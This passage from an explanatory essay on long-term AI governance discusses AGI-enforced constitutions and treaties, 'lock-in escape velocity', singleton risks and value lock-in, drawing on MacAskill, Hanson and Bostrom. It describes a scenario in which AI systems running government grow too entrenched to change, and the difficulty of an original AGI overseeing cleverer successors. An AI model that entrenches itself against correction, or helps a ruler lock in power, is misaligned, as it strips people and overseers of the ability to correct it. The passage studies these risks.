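
If several alliances survived, they would keep competing, and eudaemonic members would slow their own alliance's growth, though possibly by very little. With the growth rates from the example of A and B, an alliance that guaranteed its eudaemonic members 1 per cent of its wealth would grow by 2.99 per cent a year. After 1,000 years it would be only about 9 per cent poorer than an alliance of automated firms alone. Eudaemonic agents might therefore find partners willing to accept such terms, especially in a war where losing would be much worse than growing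 slightly more slowly.

### Could AI make commitments permanent?

All these agreements need to last, and in the past no government could guarantee that its successors would keep one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. A dominant power would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and keep copies of that AGI in several places. The power would also design its military and police systems to obey the constitution. Whenever the enforcers learned or changed, the original AGI would check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

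Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. To verify this, they would need to understand the inner workings of AI systems far better than anyone does now. Without placing A and B under one government, such a treaty could stop B from abandoning its tax.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that countries might make irrevocable commitments on their own, such as a promise to retaliate after an attack even if retaliation harmed them too. A credible promise could protect a state that had fallen behind by deterring a much richer rival. But two countries that made incompatible promises might be unable to avoid a disaster that neither wanted.

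In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values change. Software does not wear out with age, but it gradually works less well as programmers modify it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

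Checking against the original AGI would prevent some of the changes Hanson has in mind, because its file would not change. But like the overseer in a safety pact, the original might struggle to judge successors that had become much cleverer than it was. It would also have to apply its instructions to a world their writers had never imagined.

A ruler could gain permanent control in stages. The Forethought essay describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40, a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". Their chance of success depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per stage, they would have only about a 35 per cent chance of keeping power through ten stages, or a little over 10,000 years. If it started at 10 per cent and halved with each stage, they would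 have about an 81 per cent chance of keeping power forever.

### When the authority goes wrong

The same permanence makes a bad singleton extremely dangerous. When one state in a world of many adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers an example. A singleton would have no such neighbours, and Bostrom acknowledges that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Surveillance and mind control might then make the singleton impossible to remove. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by maintaining different societies within its territory.

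Competition also pressures rulers to let people invent things and criticise mistakes. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could simply avoid all change, whereas rulers with rivals have to work out which changes are safe. Assadi therefore urges great caution about promoting world government and thinks promoting coordination among many powers may be better.

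Rebellion might not help either. The Forethought essay suggests that a dictator could design citizens who sincerely supported the regime, leaving no dissidents to suppress. The essay also warns that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A cruel singleton could be worse than competition among eudaemonic and joyless agents, because it could fill the world with suffering, whereas competition might leave very little of value.

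### Fixing values too early

Even a well-meaning authority might preserve the wrong things. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed description of human values will fit badly with the new circumstances that advanced AI creates. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which designers in 2026 give too little weight to the possible sentience of digital minds. By 2050 people recognise the mistake, but the AI systems that run the government have become too entrenched to change. A constitution written to protect eudaemonic humans could likewise leave conscious uploads in misery.

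Deciding what the next generation will value could also end one source of moral progress. Young people have often rejected their parents' views, sometimes rightly, and the Forethought essay raises the concern that designed minds might never do so. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that how values, institutions and the distribution of power become locked in could substantially affect the long-term future even if humanity survives.

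In his book, MacAskill proposed a long period of reflection before any irreversible decision, and rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. He recognised that this would mean making some institutions permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias review that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries could itself lock values in. He accepted that competition might eventually make values converge, but expected a central regulator to do so much sooner.

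Hanson's objection is strongest against a body that can regulate anything. A treaty that restricts only copying, or only the taxation of automated firms, leaves its members free to disagree about everything else. Forethought's *Better Futures* proposes making commitments explicitly temporary. This would let people correct mistakes, but each expiry date would also give the fastest-growing members a chance to leave.

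The time available for reflection depends on how quickly the gap between competitors widens. State A's wealth relative to B's falls by only about a tenth in the first century, so A could spend decades negotiating. If uploads doubled every day and some lineages refused all restraint, the others might have only weeks to reach an agreement.
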